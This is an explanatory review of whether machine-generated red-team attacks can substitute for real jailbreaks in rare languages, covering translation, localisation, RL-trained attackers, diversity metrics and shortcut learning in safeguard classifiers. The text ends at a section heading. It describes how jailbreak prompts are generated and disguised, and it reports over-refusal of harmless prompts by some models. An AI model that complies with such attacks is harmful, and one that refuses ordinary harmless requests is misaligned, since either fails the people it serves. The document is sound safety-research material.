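# Can machine-generated red-team data stand in for real attacks in rare languages, dialects and domains?

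## The question, and how stand-in attacks are made

Red-team data is a collection of prompts written to make an AI model misbehave. Some ask outright for dangerous instructions, hateful text or someone's private details. Others wrap the request in a role-play or a false claim of authority. Developers test a model before release by running these prompts against it and counting the harmful answers. They also use the prompts as training data. They pair each attack with a refusal or a safe reply and train the model on the pairs, or they use the attacks to train a safeguard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or harmful.

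Most of this data is in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages, even widely used ones. Less widely used languages have very little data. Khmer has about 17 million speakers, but *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) describes its safety evaluation as largely unexplored. Many dialects and specialised trades also have little data. A rare input distribution is a kind of input for which few real attack examples exist. The usual remedy is to use synthetic attacks, which are red-team prompts produced wholly or partly by a machine, including by machine translation. The question is whether synthetic attacks can stand in for real ones.

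The worry about rare languages goes back to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), in which Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful English instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with under 1% of them in English, but with 79% when the attacker could use whichever of four low-resource languages (languages with little digital text to train on) worked for a given instruction. Later models do not all behave this way. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag found that translation raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 13.7% for one open model, Olmo-3.1-32B, and lowered it from 13% to 5.3% for another, Llama-3.3-70B. Several recent models are also safer in Korean than in English.

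### Counting failures

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that draw an answer that a judge, either a model or a person, considers harmful. If a developer sends 200 attacks and the judge marks 30 answers as harmful, the ASR is 15%. If a stricter judge also counts 10 vague, half-helpful answers, the ASR is 20% for the same model.

The judge is usually another language model, so it makes mistakes too. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of attacks built around ten countries, compared its judge, GPT-5.2, with human annotators on 700 answers. They agreed on 82.9% of the answers, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.66. That is decent agreement, but a gap of a few points between two languages could still come from the judge's errors.

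A low ASR can also mean that the model did not understand the question. In the GPT-4 experiment, Yong and colleagues used a third label, "unclear", for nonsense and for answers that neither helped nor refused. Attacks succeeded 29% of the time in Hmong and 53% in Zulu. In Hmong, 67% of the answers were unclear and fewer than 5% were refusals, so the low success rate mostly reflects GPT-4's failure to understand the language rather than safer behavior.

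Or the model may refuse many requests, including harmless ones. Test designers measure this over-refusal by writing a harmless twin for each attack, with similar wording and an innocent aim. On one of the test sets that Neuwinger and colleagues built, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated attacks but refused 32% of the harmless twins. Some of those refusals were probably fair, because native or fluent speakers who checked a sample of the prompts accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

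Safeguard models need a different score because they do not answer prompts but estimate the probability that a text is harmful. Somebody then has to choose the threshold above which to block a text. Precision is the share of blocked texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that get blocked. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) sums up this trade-off over all thresholds. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare 20 models on Southeast Asian languages. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items in the test, so 60 out of 100 is poor if half the items are harmful but respectable if a tenth are.

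### Why real examples are scarce

Insults are easy to collect in many languages because people post them at one another. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists fifteen datasets of toxic text and labels ten as human-written, including one with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. Attacks on chatbots are much scarcer because they exist only where people have already tried to break a model. A developer who wants them in Khmer will probably have to pay someone to write them.

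That is slow and expensive, and few people qualify. *XL-SafetyBench* used two annotators per country, each a native speaker with a degree, relevant expertise and at least 15 years of living there, and they only had to choose among candidates that a model had drafted. The material is also unpleasant to work with. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a Korean and English test about national security and public safety, had contributors opt in to sensitive content and gave them wellness resources.

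Another obstacle to using a machine is that well-aligned language models, because of their safety training, often refuse to write an attack or even translate one. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a workaround. A safeguard model flags unsafe data, about 5% of the total, and this goes to Google's conventional translation service because that service does not refuse it, whatever the quality of its translations. The rest of the data can go to a language model.

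Refusals can also bias a test without anyone noticing. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, warn that this happens when a translator refuses some prompts and researchers drop them without saying so. In two of their seven source collections, 978 of 6,820 translations failed the first round of checks. In a pilot, they had seen failures caused by refusals, broken formatting and missing turns of conversation. Repeated attempts reduced the 978 failures to four. But an audit of the wider collection found that 1.2% of the items it covered had passed every format check even though their content was still in English.

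### Two meanings of transfer

Synthetic data can be used for testing or for training, and whether it transfers is a separate question for each. A synthetic test transfers if it finds the failures that real attacks would find. Synthetic training data transfers if training on it makes real attacks succeed less often.

Translation can expose a model's weaknesses without producing data that helps fix them. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that translated malicious prompts drew unsafe answers more often in lower-resource languages. It also reports training a model on translations of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between model answers. Training in high-resource languages lowered the rate of harmful answers, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement.

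Stand-in attacks can also make a bad test but still be useful for training. Stilted prompts that no Khmer speaker would type make a bad test because a model may misread them, or refuse them for reasons unrelated to real attacks. But a model that learns to refuse them might still learn something general. Neuwinger and colleagues found a hint of this when their machine-made training data improved safety in languages it did not contain by nearly as much as in the languages it did. However, learning that carries over to new languages may not carry over to real attacks, which aren't written from the researchers' templates.

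Translated and native-speaker attacks can have the same ASR but succeed on different requests. Suppose a developer tests 200 harmful requests, each in a translated version and a version written by a native speaker. Each set draws 30 harmful answers, an ASR of 15%. If only 10 requests succeed in both versions, fixing every failure the translations revealed would still leave 20 native-speaker failures. An equal ASR is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, and many studies report only the ASR.

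Answering either question directly requires real attacks, but researchers use stand-ins because they lack those attacks. They work around this by comparing machine-made prompts with the best human-made ones they can get, or by taking a language or domain where real data is plentiful and treating it as scarce.

### From native authors to trained attackers

Methods of making red-team data differ in how closely their output resembles what a real attacker would type. Suppose, for example, that a developer starts with an invented, harmless request, "Write a news item saying that the mayor of Chicago has banned umbrellas," and wants something like it for Khmer.

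Prompts that people have actually used are the closest to real attacks. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) mentions one Korean dataset built from jailbreaks found in online forums, which is realistic but lacks broad coverage. The next closest are native-authored prompts, which native speakers write from scratch in the target language. For part of their benchmark, Tasawong and colleagues had annotators from seven Southeast Asian countries list 1,338 locally important topics, then write safe and unsafe prompts about each. A Cambodian author working this way might write a request for a post falsely announcing that this year's Water Festival boat races will take place in a swimming pool. Such prompts have no English counterpart to compare them with, and the annotators still follow guidelines, which real attackers do not.

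Localised prompts still start from an English original. They keep its harmful aim but replace foreign people, places and institutions with local ones. A prompt is transcreated when human experts make these replacements. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, native Korean speakers picked out the names that tied a prompt to the United States, translated the text, put in comparable Korean names and then translated the result back into English to check that the intent had survived. The organisers barred them from using AI tools to write prompts. The scoring questions also had to change, because a question about an American military site can't be used to judge an answer about a Korean one. In the invented case, the transcreator has to work out what the joke is, which is the absurdity of banning an everyday object. The mayor of Chicago becomes the governor of Phnom Penh, and the umbrella might become the krama,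 a checked scarf that many Cambodians wear.

Slot templates leave that decision to models, which turn the request into "Write a news item saying that [official] of [place] has banned [object]" and then fill the slots with local material. Kim and colleagues take this material from laws, court decisions, news portals and online communities. Removing the harmful words from the sentence also makes a cautious model less likely to refuse to translate it. But the frame is still English. If the model filling the slots picks "umbrella" again, or an official who has no power to ban anything, the prompt is grammatical and local but slightly wrong in a way that only a Cambodian would notice.

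Direct translation puts the prompt into another language but keeps its original people, places and laws. A prompt about the mayor of Chicago is still about the mayor of Chicago in Khmer, which would be an odd target for a Cambodian user. The method is attractive because it is cheap. Al Sahili and colleagues projected that translating all seven of their collections into 11 languages would cost between $97 and $145. Human correction can fix some of the problems. Tasawong and colleagues used Google's machine translation as a first draft for another part of their benchmark and let annotators make the wording more natural, and ruder where a real user would be rude. But correction cannot add a harm that was missing from the English set. For example, translating generic English scam prompts will not produce one about *jeonse* fraud, an example Choi and colleagues give in explaining the design of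 *XL-SafetyBench*. *Jeonse* is a Korean system in which a tenant gives the landlord a large lump-sum deposit.

In free generation, someone prompts a model to write attacks without an English original, either with an instruction alone (zero-shot) or with a few examples to imitate (few-shot). In the umbrella case, the model gets a request for false Cambodian news items and produces whatever it associates with Cambodia. If it knows little Khmer and little about the country, the data will reflect both gaps. *XL-SafetyBench* shows how many other steps can be added to generation. Models with web search proposed harms specific to each country, other models screened them, and native speakers chose which to use. An attacking model then disguised the requests and kept the versions that worked.

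The last method trains the attacking model. *SAGE* (2025) traces it to 2022 work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who generated attacks by zero-shot and few-shot prompting, supervised learning, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and training adjusts the attacker's parameters to make high-scoring prompts more likely. Over many rounds, the attacker becomes good at breaking that target. Unless someone adds a term for it, the score doesn't reflect whether a Khmer speaker would ever write such a prompt. Training on this score can also lead to mode collapse, where the attacker keeps producing the few kinds of prompt that already work.

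This ordering is rough. A direct translation of a clever human-written attack is ingenious but contains no local knowledge, while a freely generated prompt about *jeonse* may contain local knowledge but no ingenuity. Which is the better stand-in depends on whether the model is vulnerable to the trick or weak on the topic.

Translation is still the primary way of creating datasets, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 papers selected from about 1,500. This is a qualitative judgement, and the review covers only papers in English, so locally published work may look different. The review also finds that translation has repeatedly changed meanings and misled safety labelling.

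Studies disagree on how useful translated data is for training. LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, performed worse when naively translated data was added to its training set. CultureGuard, a safeguard model trained on 386,000 culturally adapted samples in nine languages, beat models trained on translated English. In Hindi, 40,000 translated samples that had passed a quality filter worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, which suggests that poor translation is part of the problem. For most low-resource languages, translating text into English and classifying it there detected toxicity better than multilingual classifiers did. Where that works, a developer may need few examples in the rare language, at least for harms that are still recognisable in English.

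## Why generated attacks lose variety

Translated attacks are about as varied as their English originals, and attacks built from slot templates vary only in what fills the slots. A model that writes attacks freely has to supply all the variety itself, and the standard way of training such a model pushes it towards repetition. It will probably stop producing the kinds of attack it already seldom wrote first, which is a particular problem for rare languages and dialects.

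### What the training rewards

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes the prompt $x$, and let the reward $R(x)$ be the judge's average harm score, from 0 to 1, over all the answers the target might give. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x)$$

This sum is a weighted average of the rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if the attacker puts all its probability on the best-scoring prompt, or splits it among prompts that tie for best. Mode collapse is therefore the optimum of this objective, and real training moves towards that optimum without reaching it.

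Suppose there are only three kinds of attack, with rewards of 0.9 for role-play, 0.8 for false claims of authority and 0.3 for emotional appeals. A generator that maximises reward produces only role-play, even though false authority works nearly as well. If the developer then trains the target to refuse role-play, the other two kinds may still get through. Sampling in proportion to reward divides each reward by the total of 2, which gives 45% role-play, 40% false authority and 15% emotional appeals. This adds variety but lowers the average reward from 0.9 to 0.77.

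Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of training methods that dates from 2021, are designed to make a model sample each prompt in proportion to its score. The proportion applies to individual prompts, not to types of attack. If role-play has a thousand possible wordings and a dialect attack has only ten, and all of them score equally well, the dialect attack gets about 1% of the samples.

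Many developers also subtract a penalty when the attacker drifts away from a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before training. The penalty is meant to keep the prompts readable. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the optimum for this version:

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's probability of writing the prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model writes the three kinds of attack equally often, the shares are as follows.

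| Kind of attack | Reward | Maximise reward | In proportion to reward | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | Strong penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.9 | 100% | 45% | 73% | 41% |
| False authority | 0.8 | 0% | 40% | 27% | 37% |
| Emotional appeal | 0.3 | 0% | 15% | 0.2% | 22% |

A strong penalty preserves only the variety that the reference model already had. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply a prompt's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1. If the reference model writes a Khmer prompt once in 10,000 attempts, the trained attacker will write fewer than three per 10,000. A weak penalty raises this limit so high that it hardly matters, but the highest-scoring kind of prompt then displaces the others.

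### How a rare kind of attack goes missing

Suppose a generator produces a certain kind of attack once in 10,000 prompts, and a developer draws 10,000 prompts independently. The chance that none of them is of this kind is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

The developer would need about 30,000 prompts to be 95% sure of getting even one such attack. One example isn't enough to measure how often such attacks succeed, and it is unlikely to teach a model much.

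The formula uses how often the generator produces an attack, not how often it occurs among real attacks, so an attack can be common among real users and still be absent from the data. Suppose one kind of attack is missing from the generated set but makes up 30% of real attacks in some dialect. If it succeeds 60% of the time and everything else succeeds 10% of the time, the real attack success rate is 25%, but the generated test would show 10%. Drawing more prompts from the same generator would make the estimate more precise without moving it much closer to 25%.

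For classifiers, such as safeguard models, there is a well-known theorem about this kind of mismatch. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010):

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error of a classifier $h$ on real prompts. The first term on the right is its error on the synthetic prompts it learned from. The second term is half the distance between the two distributions, measured using the family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that $h$ belongs to. This distance is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on synthetic prompts and how often it disagrees on real ones. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on the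 two distributions together. So a safeguard model will do well on real attacks if it does well on synthetic ones, the two are similar, and a single classifier could do well on both.

This is only an upper limit. If the synthetic error is 3%, half the distance is 0.40 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, then the real error is at most 48%, but it may well be 4%. A developer with no real attacks can't calculate the limit, because estimating the distance takes a sample of real prompts and estimating $\lambda$ takes labelled ones. Large neural networks are also flexible enough to tell almost any two datasets apart, which pushes half the distance towards 1 and makes the limit meaningless. The theorem is about classification errors, so it does not bound the ASR of a chat model. It supports the general worry about mismatch, but it can't show how bad the mismatch is for Khmer.

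The judge can also make a rare kind of attack disappear. If the earlier example included a fourth kind, dialect requests that draw harmful answers as often as role-play does, an accurate judge would give it a reward of 0.9, and proportional sampling would give it 31% of the prompts. If the judge could not interpret the dialect and scored every answer as harmless, the reward and the share would both be 0. If it caught one success in nine, the reward would be 0.1 and the share about 5%. Under the version with a penalty, the dialect attacks would not vanish, but training would still shift probability away from them. The developer would probably not notice, because the same judge usually computes the success rate.

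### What trained attackers produce

The collapse is severe in practice, and success rates don't show it. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) had several attackers write 1,024 prompts each against a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then grouped the successful prompts by similarity and counted the groups. The table below gives averages over three runs. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximises reward.

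| Attacker | Success rate | Successful prompts | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples, no training | 2.5% | 26 | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 36.8% | 376 | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |

PPO produced 939 successful prompts, but they amounted to three different attacks. The attacker without reinforcement learning produced only 26 successful prompts, nearly all of them different. A developer who looked only at the success rate would choose PPO, and would learn less about the target's weaknesses than from the other attacker's 26 prompts.

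Yun and colleagues found the same pattern in the subject matter. They used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that sorts harmful content into 11 hazard categories, as the judge. In the samples they print, the prompts from each earlier method fall into a single category. The GFlowNet attacker kept generating reworded questions about how to find out where somebody lives, and an attacker with a novelty bonus kept generating prompts about weaknesses in computer networks.

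Their remedy is to change the target during the search. After some training steps, they train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its starting state and let it search again. In the example with three kinds of attack, the reward for role-play would fall from 0.9 to nearly 0, and false authority would become the attacker's best option. The diversity of the prompts stopped growing after about five rounds. By then the attacks covered 6 of the 11 categories, and the extra training had added only about 6% to the running time.

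Yun and colleagues then tested each method's attacks against a target trained to refuse the other's. Their attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on theirs. Their full results also show how erratic a defence becomes when it is trained on attacks that have lost variety. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on GFlowNet attacks and tested it on prompts from the attacker with the novelty bonus. It blocked 67% on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have blocked practically everything in two runs and practically nothing in the third.

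Even six categories is a generous count, because the printed example for one of them, specialised advice, is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which most people would not call an attack. It counted because the judge flagged it. The defence rates averaged 99.7%, but the opponents in these tests were all other machines whose output the same kind of judge had scored, so the rates are weak evidence of performance against human attackers.

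If GFlowNets aim for variety, it may seem odd that they collapse too. Kwon and colleagues blame the difficulty of estimating one number. To sample in proportion to reward, the attacker must satisfy $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the total reward of all possible prompts. Nobody can add that up, so the standard method estimates $Z$ during training, and a bad estimate can make the attacker settle on a narrow set of high-scoring prompts. Their alternative compares prompts in pairs, with this loss:

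$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

If role-play gets three times the reward of an emotional appeal, the attacker should write it three times as often, and $Z$ cancels out of this ratio. The loss is zero for every pair only when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards, so the ideal attacker is the same as before, though it is easier to reach. With the other settings fixed, this change raised the number of distinct attacks from 67 to 108. Ignoring pairs with almost equal rewards, where the difference is mostly noise, raised it to 121.

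Kwon and colleagues made another change that could cause problems in rare languages. They give no reward to a prompt whose least likely words are too improbable according to a reference model. Judges sometimes give gibberish a moderate harm score, and without a safeguard both kinds of GFlowNet drifted into gibberish and found no successful attacks. They chose this filter over a simpler one based on the probability of the whole prompt, partly because the simpler filter penalised rare words such as proper names. But a reference model trained on little Khmer, or little of some dialect, would give many ordinary words a low probability, so both filters might reject genuine prompts along with the gibberish. The experiment was in English, so it does not show how often this would happen.

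### Putting the variety in by hand

A developer can specify variety directly instead of relying on training to produce it. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a 154-cell grid of 14 risk categories, such as privacy or hate, and 11 attack styles, such as role play or slang. They tell the attacker which cell to aim for. The reward is the product of three scores: how harmful the answer is, how well it fits the category, and how well the prompt fits the style. A harmful answer in the wrong cell therefore gets a low reward. Four attackers each cover some of the styles, and each cell has its own store of its most successful prompts, so prompts from easy cells can't displace those from difficult ones.

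Against three open models, this method filled 96% to 98% of the cells. An ordinary GFlowNet filled 74% to 80%, and REINFORCE, a basic method that maximises reward, filled 58% to 68%. To check whether the attackers had just learned to exploit the model that labelled the styles, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel them. Their method still scored highest on a measure combining harmfulness and coverage.

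In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) varied the attacker's instructions. They had a large model list specific examples of each harmful goal and ways to disguise a request, then combined these into 36,220 different training instructions. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals it practised, and from 21% to 29% on goals held back from training.

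Even with such varied instructions, the successful attacks were slightly less diverse after training than before. The team then added a reward for attacks that differed from a set written by the untrained model. With one group of settings, the reward slightly reduced success on the goals used in training but raised it on goals held out of training, and the attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. When the team added the reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training failed almost completely.

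The gain on held-back goals matters most for rare inputs, since a language or trade with no real attack data resembles a goal that the attacker never practised. The evidence is thin, however, because Padmakumar and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so luck could account for some of the difference, and they neither trained nor tested the attacker specifically for languages other than English. They also found that success on some held-back goals peaked early in training and then declined while success on the practised goals was still rising. A developer who uses the practised goals to decide when to stop may therefore train for too long.

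In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI described a method that separates variety from effectiveness. A model first generated a wide range of attack goals, then reinforcement learning trained an attacker to achieve them, with a reward for differing from its earlier attempts. The newer work differs mainly in how it specifies the goals and how much of the scoring it can automate.

### Measuring variety

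The simplest measures count the words or short phrases that prompts share, so a paraphrase scores as new. A more common measure uses an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) so that prompts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two prompts is 0 if their vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, and the diversity score is the average distance over all pairs. Kwon and colleagues grouped similar prompts and counted the groups. This method relies on the same kind of embedding, and the count depends on how similar two prompts must be to share a group.

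Embedding distance can be high even when all the prompts are about the same thing. Yun and colleagues saw this with the earlier attackers, which scored fairly well on cosine distance but stuck to a few hazard categories. They proposed a measure that ignores wording and is, in effect, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. The score would be about 0.83 for an attacker that spread its prompts evenly over six categories, and 0 for one that only asked for people's addresses.

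Category coverage is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it depends on who drew up the categories. One of the 11 styles in the grid used by Wang and colleagues is "uncommon dialects", defined as the use of rare linguistic patterns to confuse a model. It accounts for 14 of the 154 cells, so an attacker that never used it could still cover 91% of the grid. Their attackers covered more than that, so they must have filled some of the dialect cells. But one prompt is enough to fill a cell, and a language model classifies which prompts count as dialect. The attackers were also built on GPT-2, an English model from 2019. Odd-sounding English could therefore fill all 14 cells even if no dialect speaker would recognise any of it as dialect.

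The measures based on embeddings have a similar weakness. Yun, Kwon, Padmakumar and their colleagues all used the same small embedding model, which was trained on English. It may place two very different Khmer prompts close together because it cannot distinguish their meanings, or place two spellings of the same dialect word far apart. Its scores, high or low, would therefore mean little outside English.

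All these measures describe how spread out a set of prompts is, but a widely spread set can still miss the attacks that matter. Ten thousand English prompts about fraud, hate and weapons may be very diverse yet contain nothing about *jeonse* deposits. A better measure would be the share of real attacks that have a close counterpart in the generated set. Computing it requires a sample of real attacks, although a few hundred might be enough for a rough estimate.

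None of these experiments compared the variety of real attacks, in any language, with that of generated ones. The closest is a baseline in which Wang and colleagues placed two existing collections of harmful prompts, SafetyDataset and AdvBench, into their grid. The collections filled only 11% to 13% of the cells. This is not evidence that people are less inventive than machines, because language models helped to write parts of the collections, and most of the prompts are plain requests, which leaves the columns for role play, slang and other disguises nearly empty. The result does show that standard collections make poor seeds for an attacker.

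### When a classifier learns the phrasing

Repetition also causes problems in training, even if every label is correct. In generated safety data, the harmless examples are often questions and the harmful ones are often commands. Suppose a training set for Khmer contains harmless prompts like "How do I tie a krama?" and harmful ones like "Write a news item saying that the governor has banned the krama." A classifier can get nearly every label right by checking whether the prompt begins with "how" or "write", which researchers call shortcut learning. It would then block a request to write a poem about the Water Festival and allow a harmful request phrased as a question.

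Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for it in existing safeguard models. They began with the training data of WildGuard, much of which is synthetic, and scored how strongly each word went with each label. The score for a word $w$ and a label $y$ is

$$p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

which is high when the word is common and its presence makes the label much more likely. The five items most typical of harmless prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The researchers then strung together random words from the list most typical of harmful prompts. The results were meaningless, so a safeguard model should have let them pass. WildGuard and another model, NemoGuard, wrongly rejected more of them as the number of such words grew, and rejected fewer when the words came from the general vocabulary.

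The study also compared the wording of the training data with six test sets, including ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real users sent to a chatbot. Words typical of harmless training examples made up 33% of the average harmless prompt in the training data but only 11% in ToxicChat. Real users seem to phrase harmless requests in many more ways than the training data covers. On ToxicChat, WildGuard detected 91% of the harmful prompts, but only 57% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. On XSTest, where the harmless prompts use much the same words as the training data, 98% of the flagged prompts were harmful.

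Those precision figures overstate the effect of wording, because a much smaller share of prompts is harmful in ToxicChat than in XSTest, and that alone lowers precision. WildGuard also appears to do more than spot keywords, since it caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts even though they are full of words typical of harmless ones. So the shortcut seems to explain false alarms better than missed attacks, at least for this model.

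Removing the shortcut after training is difficult. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its keywords, and subtracted the model's score for the shuffled version from its score for the original. When they did this for the words typical of harmful prompts, precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0% but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%, so the model raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. It had apparently relied on those words for some of its correct answers, and removing their influence did not make it better at interpreting the prompts.

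Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model processes, also rely on surface cues. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that defences trained on data with obvious cues missed 73% to 86% of attacks without those cues and wrongly flagged 25% to 71% of harmless content. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting a single word or symbol typical of attacks increased false refusals by up to 50%, and that accuracy dropped by up to 40% on topics outside the training data.

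The same is true of classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) scores such classifiers by the chance that they rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 1.0 with the telltale words in place and fell below 0.10 once they were removed. The classifiers then nearly always ranked the harmless prompt higher, which suggests that the remaining words pointed to the opposite label.

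It is better to deal with the problem before training. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard model for Southeast Asia built on generated data, with several steps meant to prevent repetition. Each prompt starts from a combination of country, topic, type of request and safety label, with 53 topics ranging from food to territorial disputes. The less often one of these values has come up, the more likely the system is to choose it next. Six personas, ranging from a child aged 6–12 to a person in their sixties or seventies, vary the voice. Another model then paraphrases the prompts.

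Finally, a filter removes examples that are too easy. It uses a bag-of-words classifier, which records the words in a prompt but ignores their order, so it can detect shortcuts based on individual words but not the prompt's intent. The classifier weights each word by how strongly it is associated with the harmless or harmful label, then adds up the weights. If the total predicts an example's label with high confidence, the example probably teaches a model little beyond the shortcut. The filter deletes the most predictable 0.2% of the data, recalculates the weights on the rest, and repeats until the words alone no longer predict the labels well or it reaches 100 rounds.

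Filtering reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language, and the model trained on the smaller set performed about as well as the one trained on the full set, so the deleted examples were evidently redundant. It is harder to tell whether deleting them made the model less dependent on phrasing, because scores on the same tests would probably also have been similar if the filter had only saved computing time. Tasawong and colleagues found that 200,000 examples per language gave a competitive average score, but they kept the larger set because the smaller ones covered rare and culturally specific cases poorly.

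## Translated prompts against machine-localised prompts

A developer who starts from existing English attacks gets variety from the originals rather than from a generator. The developer still has to choose whether to only translate those attacks or also give them local people, places and institutions. Several teams have compared the two options with a matched design, in which they make a translated version and a localised version of each English request, called the seed. They send both versions to the same model and have the same judge score the answers. Since every seed appears in both sets, neither set can score higher just because it was given easier topics.

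Suppose both versions succeed for $a$ of the $n$ seeds, only the localised version succeeds for $b$ seeds, and only the translated version succeeds for $c$. The difference in ASR is then

$$\frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The gap depends only on $b-c$, so, as noted earlier, it can be zero even if the two versions succeed on different requests.

### Two ways of localising a prompt

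CAGE, the system that Kim and colleagues built for Korean, draws its seed prompts from six public collections of English attacks. Six large models sort the prompts into 12 categories of harm, and the system keeps only those on which all six agree. A model then turns each prompt into a "Semantic Mold", a sentence with labelled slots in place of its content. The slots depend on the category. For example, a prompt about illegal activities needs an action and a target, and may also have a method and a condition. If the original lacks a required element, the model adds it.

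The system collects Korean material for the slots in two ways. For crimes and privacy violations, it takes article names from legal codes and uses them to search for court decisions. For insults and prejudice, it searches news portals and online communities, takes keywords from the posts with the most views and comments, and searches again with those. Gathering about 500 items for one category takes around five minutes. Khmer has fewer searchable archives, so a language model suggests sources and a native-speaking expert checks them. Finally, a model receives the mold, the local material and three or four worked examples, and writes a new prompt in the target language.

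The mold specifies what a prompt should contain, but not how to phrase it. The action is also a slot, so the harm can change. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a request about smuggling drugs across the US-Mexico border became a request about contaminating drinking water, because the local material was an article of the Korean Criminal Act about water. Both are illegal, but a model may refuse one more readily than the other for reasons unrelated to Korea.

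Neuwinger and colleagues change less of the prompt. They built their dataset, MSafeTemp, from 200 plain requests in HarmBench, a standard English test, and 2,500 prompts in WildGuardMix, the data used to build the WildGuard safeguard model. Nearly all of the WildGuardMix prompts disguise the request in some way. Google's Gemma 4 31B finds the short phrases that make a prompt harmful, usually one to three words each, and replaces them with tags that name their type, such as an illicit substance. Gemma then translates the harmless frame that remains.

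A different model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checks first that the template makes sense by itself, and then that the translation has kept the meaning and the tags. When a translation fails, Gemma corrects only the faulty phrases, in up to three rounds. Gemma also paraphrases each template twice, which gives three templates per seed and language.

It then refills the tags to make generic, local and harmless versions of each prompt. For the template "Write a news item announcing [decree]," a generic version might have a mayor ban bicycles, a local version might have the governor of Phnom Penh ban the krama, and a harmless version might announce the real dates of the Water Festival. Each template gets up to five generic versions. The judge checks every finished prompt again and rejected about 1% of the generic harmful ones. Harmless versions were much harder to make. The judge accepted only 52%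 of the candidates from WildGuardMix and 61% of those from HarmBench. Most of the rejected HarmBench candidates were still unsafe.

The local names come from a cultural card, which lists groups, organisations, historical events and contested ideas for one language. Gemma writes the cards and Google's Gemini checks them. The team reviewed cards by hand only for the few languages its members knew. A further check rejects names that don't suit the frame, such as those that would turn a victim into a perpetrator. Only 27% to 28% of the templates passed this check. Gemma may also rephrase the sentence around a local name to make it read naturally.

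### Higher success in all 16 comparisons

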